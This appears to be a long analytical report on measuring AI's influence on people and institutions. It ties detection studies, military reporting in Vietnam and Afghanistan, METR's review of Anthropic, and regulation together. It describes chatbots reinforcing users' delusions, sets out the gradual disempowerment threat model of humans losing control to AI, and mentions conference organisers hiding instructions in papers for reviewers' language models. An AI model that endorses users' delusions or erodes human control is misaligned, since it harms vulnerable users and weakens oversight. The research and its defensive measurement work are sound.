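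The size of the increase is much less certain. One author checked 194 conversations by hand and found that only 35 percent of those the automated grader had labelled as expressive really were, although the grader found 78 percent of the true cases. If it labels 20 percent of conversations as expressive, the true share is about 9 percent (0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78). Most of the mistakes involved people who gave personal details while asking for something practical, such as listing their symptoms before asking what a medicine does. Part of the rise may have come from users learning to give more background because it improved the answers. Newer models may also have prompted them to say more, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

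These mixed conversations also suggest that OpenAI's 1.9 percent understates how much personal material people share, because a frightened patient's question about a medicine would normally count as practical guidance.

People who donate their chat histories differ from other users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people, or 27 percent, completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) surveyed 303 users of companion chatbots, of whom 167 agreed to donate and 130 supplied usable transcripts. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) cites social stigma as one reason people keep their conversations private, so the most troubling conversations may be the least likely to reach researchers. If 27 percent of people donate and a tenth of them have had a harmful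 conversation, the true share among everyone eligible could be from 3 to 76 percent. European users have a legal right to obtain their data, which *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used to gather 300 histories, but they don't have to share it.

Some researchers look for donors who have been harmed. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, obtained 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, mostly through a support group and contacts in the media. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The team then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another, and how quickly that effect faded:

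effect after *n* turns = initial effect × 2^(−*n*/half-life).

A user's delusional message had a strong initial effect on the chatbot (5.7 in log-odds), with a half-life of about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started at only 1.25 but had a half-life of 0.8 turns, so it was the larger effect after two or three turns. The chatbot's earlier messages affected its own later ones for longer, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. A model of the conversations fitted the data far better when it included the chatbot's effect on the user.

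These results fit the idea that users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusional statements, but they can't establish it. Mehta and colleagues had no comparison group, and it would be unethical to create one by provoking delusions. If a new event in a user's life turned the whole conversation towards a conspiracy, the chatbot's statements would predict the user's next ones without having caused them. The labels could also exaggerate the connection, because the labelling model received the three previous messages along with each one it labelled. A delusional reply from the chatbot may therefore have made the user's next message look delusional too. Labelling messages without their context would avoid this, but it would make jokes and fiction harder to recognise.

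## Records of how institutions change

A court, a legislature or a scientific journal can come to depend on AI without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose a court's clerks start using AI to summarise the arguments in each case. The judges keep their views of the law, so a survey of their opinions would show no change. Ten years later, the clerks who could prepare a case unaided may have retired without training replacements. Chat logs would not reveal the problem either. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in individual conversations, and each clerk's request for a summary could be harmless. To detect this kind of change, an evaluator has to measure the institution itself.

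### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also simply by being needed, because the systems run on human work and thought.
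3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If enough systems drift away from what people want, humanity could permanently lose the ability to direct resources or influence outcomes.

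Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police, and an official can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

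The strongest objection is that capable AI would also help people defend their influence. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, credits Ryan Greenblatt and others with the point that AI agents loyal to a person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem for them. A trade union's AI might warn its members that a proposed law would weaken them, and help them fight it. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could improve them, and asks whether society could deal with problems as they emerge.

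This is a good answer to the fear that nobody would notice. It is less reassuring if the most capable AI works for companies and governments, whose interests often differ from the public's, or if people discover the problem after they have lost the means to act on it. The same answer also implies that delegation alone is not a sign of harm. A hospital that gets better shift schedules by letting AI plan them may have lost nothing it wants back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a more useful test, which is whether people could still reverse the delegation in practice.

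If Kulveit and colleagues are right, evaluators should eventually see some of these signs:

- Votes, public comments and protests have less effect on what institutions do.
- Citizens cannot understand laws or official decisions without help from AI.
- AI makes a growing share of major decisions and spends more money without supervision.
- Institutions cannot return to human work at a cost they would accept.

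The paper suggests tracking the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. This proxy is weak because human legislators also write long and tangled laws, and an AI could write a short law with consequences that few people would foresee. Researchers have mostly collected records of how much text AI wrote, which is easier to measure.

### Staffing and spending in Afghanistan

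In Afghanistan, the coalition often judged institutions by money spent, posts filled and people trained. One assessment called the police "nearly 100 percent filled" despite a shortage of officers and sergeants. The coalition judged the security forces as a whole in the same way. By 2021 the United States had spent more than $80 billion on them, and their official strength was about 300,000. That August, the Taliban captured nearly every provincial capital, and then Kabul, in about ten days.

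Some of the staffing figures were false. Khalid Payenda, who resigned as Afghanistan's finance minister days before Kabul fell, told the BBC that most of the 300,000 men counted did not exist. Officers had kept invented, dead or absent men on the rolls and pocketed their pay, as South Vietnamese commanders had done.

Even accurate staffing figures would not have shown whether the forces could operate alone. The Afghan air force had real aircraft and trained pilots, but American contractors did much of the maintenance. In January 2021, the American command that advised it estimated that none of its aircraft types would stay fit for combat for more than a few months without contractors. That estimate was more informative than the number of pilots because it covered what would happen when the support ended.

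The amount of AI-written text in an institution resembles the number of pilots. It describes what goes into the work, but people use it to support three different claims:

- AI wrote the text.
- AI changed the decision.
- The institution can no longer decide without AI.

### How much of the text AI wrote

The first large studies counted words that chatbots overuse. Liang and colleagues estimated that language models might have substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of review text at several computer science conferences. Kobak and colleagues compared word frequencies in biomedical abstracts and estimated that at least 13.5 percent of those from 2024 had been processed with a language model. These figures are now dated. Liang's method estimates the proportions of human and AI writing in a body of text, so it needs samples of AI writing for comparison. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026)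 took its samples from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. People can also start using the words that chatbots overuse. *how does congressmember use ai*, a study of such words in American congressional speeches, acknowledges that their rise does not prove that AI use rose.

Newer detectors classify whole passages. An evaluator can correct their results if the error rates are known:

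true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) makes a more elaborate correction of this kind and estimates that nearly 25 percent of webpages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. The share was much lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

How often a detector catches AI use in peer reviews depends on what the AI did. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) tested a detector called MELD on reviews of scientific papers. MELD flagged almost no human reviews and almost all reviews that a model had written from the paper alone, but only 39.5 percent of human reviews that a model had polished. It also flagged 35.5 percent of reviews at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, which had banned language models. If AI wrote all the flagged reviews from scratch,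 about 36 percent of reviews involved AI. If reviewers used AI only for polishing, the share could be as high as 90 percent (0.355 / 0.395), and MELD's very low false positive rate does not narrow that range.

ICML ran a better test in 2026, when it placed some reviewers under a ban and allowed others to use AI to understand papers and polish their writing. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report three measures of AI use under the ban:

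| Evidence of AI use under the ban | Share |
|---|---|
| Review contained phrases planted by the organisers | About 1.5% of reviews |
| Reviewer admitted it in an anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram, a commercial detector, did not classify the review as fully human | 47.8% of reviews |

The organisers had hidden instructions in each paper telling a language model to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from about 170,000. The chance of even one false alarm in some 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. But this method caught only reviewers who uploaded the paper and left both phrases in the review. The survey relied on reviewers to admit breaking a rule and excluded those the conference had already caught, and only about 7 percent of reviewers answered it. Pangram's figure may include the use of spelling and grammar tools, which the ban allowed. AI use was therefore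 probably far above 1.5 percent, but nobody can say whether it was closer to a fifth or a half.

Pangram itself estimated that AI had fully written about 21 percent of reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026).

**Parliaments.** The Economist ran Pangram on parliamentary debates in several countries. AI had helped to write about one word in ten in the British parliament, according to *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), Jutarnji list's Croatian edition of the article. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (Ritchie and Baxter, 2026) gives a figure of up to 20 percent for the Canadian House of Commons.

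Speeches from before ChatGPT's release provide a check on AI-text detectors' false positives, since no politician could have used ChatGPT to write them. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) ran 600 extracts from the Welsh parliament, half of them from before ChatGPT, through the detector Pangram. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built their own detector for written parliamentary texts from Britain and Sweden. It gives each word and pair of words a positive or negative weight and flags a text if the weights add up to zero or more.

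| Texts | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in the latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh speeches, fully or partly AI | 0 of 300 | 27% (after the 2026 election) |
| UK written statements, judged whole | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (2026) |
| UK written statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (2026) |
| Swedish motions, judged whole | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

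These rises are too large to be explained by the rate of false alarms in old texts. Finding no false alarms in 300 extracts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent, which is far below 27 percent. But the false alarm rate may change over time. The share of British statements with a flagged paragraph had already reached 3.5 percent in 2022, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Tests on old texts also cannot measure how often a detector will flag politicians who have come to write like chatbots. None of the texts that Suvanto and colleagues examined disclosed any use of AI.

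Measured AI use depends on the kind of text as much as on the country. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through Pangram and found that AI had largely written about 3 percent of floor speeches but 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", the written additions that members often use for congratulations and tributes. A single figure for Congress would mostly reflect how many tributes its members submitted.

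**Public consultations.** *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments on proposed American regulations to the rules that followed. It measures how people take part and whether language models can imitate them, but not how many comments AI wrote. Detecting AI would be harder here than in parliament, because detectors make more mistakes on short texts. A large number of comments is also poor evidence of AI use. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, a consultation on internet regulation received nearly 18 million fake comments, New York's attorney general found.

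**Courts.** An invented citation is the clearest sign of AI use in a court filing, since anyone with a legal database can check whether the case exists. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors of this kind, 1,264 of them from 2026. A citation to a nonexistent case is unlikely to be a false alarm, but the tracker's detection rate is unknown. It misses invented citations that nobody noticed and all AI-written filings with correct citations. The total would rise if lawyers made more mistakes or if judges checked more carefully.

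In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used the writing style of complaints by Americans who sued in federal court without a lawyer to estimate how common AI drafting is. The study set its threshold for detecting AI drafting using complaints from before generative AI, then subtracted the share of those it flagged from the share of later complaints it flagged. This gave an estimate of 13.9 percent of later complaints, excluding those on standard forms. The estimate covers only civil rights and certain other statutory cases, not all court filings.

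### Whether AI changed the decisions

A politician may read out an AI-written speech and still vote as before. Smith (2026) notes in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that Canadian MPs already relied on talking points from their leaders' offices and speeches written by civil servants. In those cases, AI may have replaced a human speechwriter without reducing the MP's own contribution, which was small to begin with.

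Decker looked for effects on legislation but found no difference in the substance of bills and, after accounting for members' earlier productivity, no increase in the number they introduced. AI-written speeches and tributes were more socially progressive than others from the same party, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties, but Decker thinks this reflects the models' style and members' choice of which texts to write with AI. Decker used Claude to rate ideology, so a bias in Claude could affect the result. Counting bills also leaves out oversight and help for constituents, where AI might make more difference.

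The ICML trial provides the best evidence on decisions because the organisers assigned the policy at random. They took 16,877 papers whose authors would accept reviewers using AI and moved a random tenth under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the more permissive policy were about 7 percent longer.

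This is strong evidence that the choice of policy made little difference, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, because many reviewers broke the ban. Pangram classified 58.8 percent of reviews as human in the group moved under the ban and 37.0 percent in the other group, so the policy changed AI involvement in only about 22 percent of reviews. This shrinks any measured effect, as happens in an experiment whose control group already uses chatbots.

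The difference in acceptance has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If the policy could affect acceptance only through AI involvement, the margin for the effect of AI involvement is about 10 points (2.2 / 0.22). The trial could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter to an author. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2025) found that AI-assisted reviews raised acceptance of borderline papers by about 5 points. That study was observational, but the trial does not rule out an effect of that size.

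AI could plausibly change government decisions through public consultations. *DOCKET* reports that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording between 11 and 26 percent of the time. Language models asked to comment on the same rules mostly made points that government bodies and industry had made, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not change this. If many citizens let a model decide what to say, agencies could hear less of what citizens would have said themselves. Researchers could test this by comparing how often agencies adopt wording from AI-flagged comments and from other comments on the same provision.

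AI may already have changed who uses the courts. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 percent before generative AI to 16.94 percent afterwards. The rise persisted after adjustments for earlier trends, but its timing does not prove that AI caused it. If AI did cause it, the rise could be a gain in human influence because more people are bringing claims, but it could also leave judges less time for each case. Judges quoted in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) complain that AI helps people without lawyers produce long filings with invented law. This evidence does not show that AI has changed how judges rule.

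### Whether institutions could still decide without AI

There is no good evidence yet that a court, parliament or journal has lost this ability. Judges still catch some invented citations, which shows that somebody can check them, but the ones they miss leave no record. The ICML trial is also mildly reassuring, since the conference made similar decisions when more of its reviews were human. But nearly half the reviews under the ban showed signs of AI, so the trial did not test what would happen if reviewers had to work without AI.

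Staff at the British House of Commons use AI to find earlier written questions that are at least 80 percent similar to a new one. UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) records that they also use older search tools and judge for themselves whether a question breaks the rules on repetition. When an MP asked what assessment officials had made of the AI's accuracy, the reply was that staff found it helpful, and it included no error rate. Because staff still use the older tools, they could go back to doing this task without AI, but only a test would show how well they can find duplicates that way.

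An institution could test how well it works without AI by withdrawing it temporarily. The contractors' departure was a similar test for the Afghan air force, with much worse consequences. Each year, a court might ask its clerks to prepare a random sample of cases without AI and have reviewers compare the work with that on other cases. Suppose an unaided clerk needs 10 hours for a case in 2027 and 16 hours in 2030, while a clerk with AI needs four hours in both years. The court's output would look unchanged, but its ability to work without AI would have declined.

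Even this test could be falsely reassuring if the sample is small. A court with 20 experienced clerks could do well on a sample of 5 percent of its cases if the sample needed only ten clerks, even though the whole caseload would need 200. The court would also have to count how many people could still do the work.

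## Progress reports and outside reviews

In Vietnam and Afghanistan, superiors judged commanders partly by reports that the commanders and their staffs had written. Many of these reports showed optimism bias. Similarly, a court that tested its clerks each year would probably write up the results itself, and it would have reasons to present them well.

### How optimism enters a chain of reports

Reports can become too favourable without anyone lying. Suppose a district staff has 100 accurate pieces of news, half good and half bad. It passes on all the good news but leaves out 30 percent of the bad as too minor or uncertain to mention. If two higher headquarters in turn do the same with what they receive, officials in the capital will get 50 pieces of good news and about 17 of bad. About three quarters of what they read will be good.

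The American headquarters in Saigon sometimes deliberately selected favourable facts. In a chapter of the volume by Williams and colleagues, Connable quotes Paul McCloskey, a congressman who visited the headquarters during the war. McCloskey saw a manual that told staff to give visiting members of Congress only facts that reflected well on the command's performance, and he did not recall hearing of a single unfavourable trend. Westmoreland's report to Washington for September 1967 included two figures that did not show whether the insurgents were nearer defeat: 33,970 South Vietnamese troops had been moved by air in one region, and insurgents in the fourth corps area had lost 75 more weapons than in August.

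Short tours added to the problem. Schroden, who writes about Afghanistan in the same volume, describes a "saw tooth" pattern. A new unit would arrive, judge conditions worse than its predecessor had reported, and then rate them higher and higher until it left. Suppose conditions stay at 3 on a five-point scale, but every unit rates them 2.5 when it arrives and 3.5 when it leaves six months later. Over three years, six units will each report a one-point gain. An analyst could avoid this error by comparing only the ratings from the first month of each tour.

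Officers also learned which reports brought rewards. *The Subprime Strategy Crisis* (Livieratos, 2021) examines the US Special Operations Command. One officer told Livieratos that assessments in Afghanistan served to help the commander "tell his story" to higher headquarters and Congress, not to inform him. A former Special Forces officer said that leaving body counts off briefing slides could put a career at risk. The command publicised its 1,000 air assaults in 2006 and the nearly 11,000 local police it trained in 2012, both measures of performance.

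Congress rewarded the command generously. Between 2001 and 2020 the command's personnel roughly doubled, while the American military as a whole shrank by 1.5 percent. Officers with a special operations background held one of 44 top military posts in the 15 years before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eight of 46 afterwards. Livieratos argues that these rewards encouraged the command to keep its strategy and its way of reporting. The figures fit that argument but do not prove it, because Congress wanted more commandos to hunt terrorists and might have paid for them regardless of the assessments. His interviews are better evidence of the pressure on officers, though they cannot show how common it was.

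Political leaders need progress within a term of office, and they press hardest for evidence of it when it is hard to see. Mushen and Schroden distinguish reports that go "down and in", to a commander's own planners, from those that go "up and out", to politicians who decide whether the war continues. The reports to politicians were often more optimistic, and some commanders chose measures to support a message. For example, Bithorn, drawing on a 2013 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writes that from 2009 to 2012 the coalition emphasised the number of attacks that insurgents started because it showed the most favourable trend. In Helmand province that number fell partly because insurgents had stopped making attacks they expected to lose. Meanwhile, official American reports dropped their maps of governance and security by district.

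### The end of the district ratings

For about three years, the coalition's regional commands rated each of Afghanistan's districts every quarter as under government control or influence, under insurgent control or influence, or contested. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created to audit American spending in the country, published the results. According to the radio station KUOW, the share of the 407 districts under government control fell from 72 percent in November 2015 to 54 percent in October 2018.

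The October 2018 ratings were the last. The coalition told SIGAR in 2019 that it had stopped producing them because they were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander. VOA reported that American defence officials also said the ratings did not indicate whether the strategy was effective or whether the country was becoming more secure. SIGAR disagreed. In the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Latest SIGAR Quarterly Report Now Online* (2019), it accepted that the ratings had limitations but called them the coalition's only unclassified measure that consistently tracked security on the ground.

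The military had a reasonable case against the ratings. They depended on commanders' opinions, and in 2017 the coalition made them more subjective, which it described as a methodological improvement. Part of the 18-point fall could therefore come from the change of method. But Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent* notes that senior officers had previously presented the same data as an important measure of success, and the ratings were subjective then too.

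The fall in the ratings is also more credible than an equal rise would have been, because the commands that supplied them had reason to show improvement. Their optimism may have inflated the ratings without hiding the decline.

A commander with detailed intelligence might have little use for a national percentage, which would explain why the coalition stopped using the ratings. It would not explain why the coalition stopped publishing them, since Congress and the public had no other unclassified figure. The coalition also told SIGAR that the command had no other report with information on district control. The decision therefore removed a measure that outsiders could follow without giving the commander a better one.

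SIGAR could publish unwelcome findings but could not make anyone act on them. Livieratos observes that it had less visibility and public support than the generals, so politicians had little incentive to prefer its conclusions. He suggests that the inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, provide an independent assessment team for each major command. The commander would not control the team's promotions, but the team would still depend on the commander's units for much of its data.

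### Numbers or written accounts

Assessors who agreed that the reports were too optimistic disagreed about the remedy. Connable argues that central numerical assessment is unsuited to counterinsurgency because headquarters asks units for data they cannot reliably collect, removes the local context that would explain the data, and combines the figures without a clear goal to judge them against. A senior assessment officer in Kabul estimated in 2011 that units across the country had to report more than 2,000 measures. RAND researchers interviewed about 300 NATO officials who produced or received assessments of the war, and none described the process as useful or relevant to decisions.

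That is strong evidence that the system served decision-makers badly, but weaker evidence about its accuracy, because officials can ignore a correct assessment. According to Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a notice of Connable's RAND study, Connable objects that central data are often inaccurate and misleading. He proposes replacing the process with contextual assessment, in which units would write about their own areas and could admit what they did not know.

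Connable's best example is a report from Phong Dinh province for February 1968, in which American advisers described serious threats to the mission and recommended responses. He considers such reports more honest and useful than the figures that went to Saigon. But the Tet Offensive had begun at the end of January, so advisers would have found it hard to write an optimistic report in February. A better test would compare province reports from late 1967 with the hamlet grades from the same places to see which gave more warning.

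Westmoreland's report for September 1967 shows that written accounts can be optimistic too. It was a long narrative that claimed, without evidence, that the morale and fighting spirit of South Vietnamese units in one region "continue to be good". Connable would reply that the report came from the top of the chain of command and consisted largely of figures. If so, who writes an account and what they have to gain from it matter more than whether they use words or numbers.

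Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed the war's data, defended systematic measurement. He acknowledged serious faults in the figures but thought patterns across many of them were informative. Bithorn quotes his conclusion that detailed analysis of the Hamlet Evaluation System's ratings confirmed them, as did other reporting systems. Connable objects that trends in data of unknown accuracy may also be wrong. The 1967 reliability study partly supports both views. It found that advisers' ratings agreed moderately well with other observers on security, but hardly at all with villagers' views of the government.

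Bithorn accepts that the hamlet system had limits. He quotes Robert Komer, who led the American pacification effort, as saying that its data gave only indirect evidence of what rural people thought. To improve the data, Bithorn would have assessors start at the beginning of a campaign, follow the same places for years and measure how people regarded their security and public services. He also borrows the term "tilt line" for the minimum popular support a campaign needs to succeed. Setting that line in advance would make it harder for a commander to redefine success later, but Bithorn does not show how to determine where it should be.

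Connable accepts that numbers can help, and Bithorn accepts subjective indicators, but they differ over what a senior leader should rely on. A consistent national series can reveal a decline that no commander wants to describe, as the Afghan district ratings did. A local account can explain the decline, but its author can also leave it out.

Schroden (2011), in *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, judged that the attempt to measure progress in Afghanistan was doing more harm than good, and put much of the blame on how the military organised assessment. He found that military doctrine gave assessment several purposes, including informing the commander, evaluating subordinate units and showing that actions had caused results, but hardly explained how to do it. He also faulted the military for not training the people who wrote and read assessments. Using the same report to inform the commander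 and evaluate units creates a conflict that better measures would not remove, since a unit has less reason to admit trouble when doing so will affect its evaluation.

### The coalition's new method

Coalition headquarters had already changed its method repeatedly. In early 2009 its assessment staff relied on weighted averages. General McChrystal then gave more weight to commanders' written judgements, and General David Petraeus returned to mostly numerical measures in 2010. When General John Allen took command in 2011, he asked for something "revolutionary". Schroden joined the staff in Kabul to help design it. The new quarterly assessment, first used in January 2012, worked as follows:

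1. Headquarters staff answered seven strategic questions in writing, with facts to support each answer. The questions are classified, but Schroden compares them to asking whether Afghan forces could secure the country.
2. Subordinate commands rated progress on the campaign's eight essential tasks. For each task they could choose one of five described levels for security, governance, the economy and relations with other countries, and they explained their choices.
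3. Each subordinate commander wrote Allen a personal letter of one or two pages.
4. The assessment staff ranked the problems that emerged by their risk to the mission, and the commanders discussed the most serious ones at a conference.

In the first round, the staff identified eleven problems of high or extremely high risk, and the commanders discussed five. The staff displayed every command's rating on the same chart, which made disagreements visible. This avoided the error of averaging ratings, which Downes-Martin had criticised.

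The design made bad news harder to leave out. Every strategic question ended with a prompt about the main obstacles to progress, and the staff asked more than one section or command the same questions. But the people carrying out the campaign still supplied the evidence of its progress. Schroden concedes that critics might call this "grading their own homework", but replies that staffs may be more candid with colleagues than with an independent team. This is plausible, especially if they expect the outsiders to publish what they hear.

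Schroden considers the method a best practice, though he helped create it. He points to Allen's satisfaction and to the decisions that followed the conferences, but neither shows that the written accounts were less optimistic than the earlier numbers. The accounts were also harder for outsiders to check. McChrystal had tried to release the main assessments, but his superiors kept them classified. Anyone with SIGAR's reports could compare the district percentages from one quarter to the next, but the public could not read the written accounts.

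The new method also required staff to predict, for each strategic question, whether the next six months would bring progress, setbacks or no change. If the governments concerned released those predictions, historians could test the method fairly by comparing them with what happened. If staffs had predicted progress 80 percent of the time and it had followed only half the time, for example, the written method would have been clearly optimistic. Headquarters dropped the task ratings in mid-2013 but kept the written answers.

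### Outside reviews of Anthropic

AI companies also report on their own work, and they too have deadlines, rivals and investors. In the most informative recent check on such a report, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. They did not examine the influence of Anthropic's products on the public, but their review shows what outsiders can find when a company gives them access.

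In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, in which it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

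The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but leaving out the uncertainty matters. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, with a 95 percent chance that the true figure is between about 1.3 and 3. Then the chance that it exceeds two is nearly one half, but a reader told only that the figure is below two would think this much less likely. The omission resembles that of the district staff that leaves out bad news because it is uncertain. Anthropic did not invent good news, since its statement matched its own best guess.

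In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate at the same time. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate depended on how they analysed the data:

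| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A single number is easier to report than a range, even for people with no stake in the figure.

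METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free in its work. The greater limit on METR's independence was that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

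That reason is plausible, since details of how a company accelerates its research would help its competitors. But outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of it had more than one reasonable interpretation. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, much as Congress had to trust officers who had seen classified assessments. Unlike those officers, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

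Anthropic's own reporting included some unfavourable findings. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that in the August report the company raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter that it had previously missed. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose, and was reassured on the assumption that it had not left out the worst, which only someone with access to internal records could check.

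Outside review may also lead a company to revise what it publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February report. In the updated version, METR anticipated changes to the report and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public text.

Reviewers of AI's influence on the public would face a harder task than METR, which could compare test scores from many models over several years. No comparable series exists for what a chatbot's users believe, and even full access to a company's records would not provide one.

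### What the law requires

Companies give METR access voluntarily, so the arrangement could end, as the district ratings did. Some laws now require outside checks. The table shows whether three sets of rules would require anyone to measure AI's effect on a population.

| Rules | Outside check | Must anyone measure effects on a population? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Annual audits; data access for approved researchers | No, though companies must assess the risk of such effects |
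| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions | No, though it covers harmful manipulation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No such requirement in its audit rule |

The Digital Services Act comes closest. It requires companies to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including any "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse and elections. This duty applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union and that the European Commission has designated. A chatbot is therefore covered only if the Commission designates it or it forms part of a designated service.

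The company then pays an independent auditor to check whether it has met its obligations. But the act does not require a survey, an experiment or a baseline. A company could argue in writing that its service has little effect on public debate, and the auditor could, without measuring anyone's opinions, examine how carefully the company had reached that view.

The act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator decides on the request, and the company can ask for changes if disclosure would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. This could give outsiders the kind of access that only company staff have had. But they would get only data that the company holds, and would have to collect evidence about users' beliefs themselves.

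The code of practice is a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. An evaluator can test for that by checking whether a model can deceive or persuade people. The word "strategic" fits a propaganda campaign much better than diffuse influence, where a model may shift opinion without anyone intending it. The code also asks developers to monitor risks after release, but lets them choose the methods.

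The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It resembles California's SB 53, which concentrates on catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An auditor using a definition like that would have no reason to look for a slow change in public opinion, because diffuse influence involves no single incident.

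## How a monitoring programme could be built

A university, a national statistics office or a group of AI companies could start measuring AI's influence on a population without a law requiring it. Before collecting data, the organisers would need to state what they suspect is happening and decide who counts as exposed, whom to compare them with and what to measure. They would also need to decide who collects the data, who publishes the results and what result would lead to action.

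### Stating the suspected path

Christopher Paul (2013), in *Foundations for Assessment*, recommends that planners write down a theory of change, which is an account of how they expect their actions to produce the result they want. In his example, planners train and arm local guards, who become more able and willing to resist insurgents. Security improves, people feel safer, more of them take part in local government, government gets better and the area becomes more stable. If such a programme fails, an assessor can tell which step failed only by measuring every step, not just the training and the stability.

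Evaluators of AI could do the same for a suspected influence. Suppose they think chatbots are making parents more favourable to private schools:

| Suspected step | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots describe private schools more favourably than the evidence supports | Ask the main chatbots the same questions every month and have independent reviewers rate the answers |
| Many parents read such answers | Count the relevant conversations in company logs and donated chat histories |
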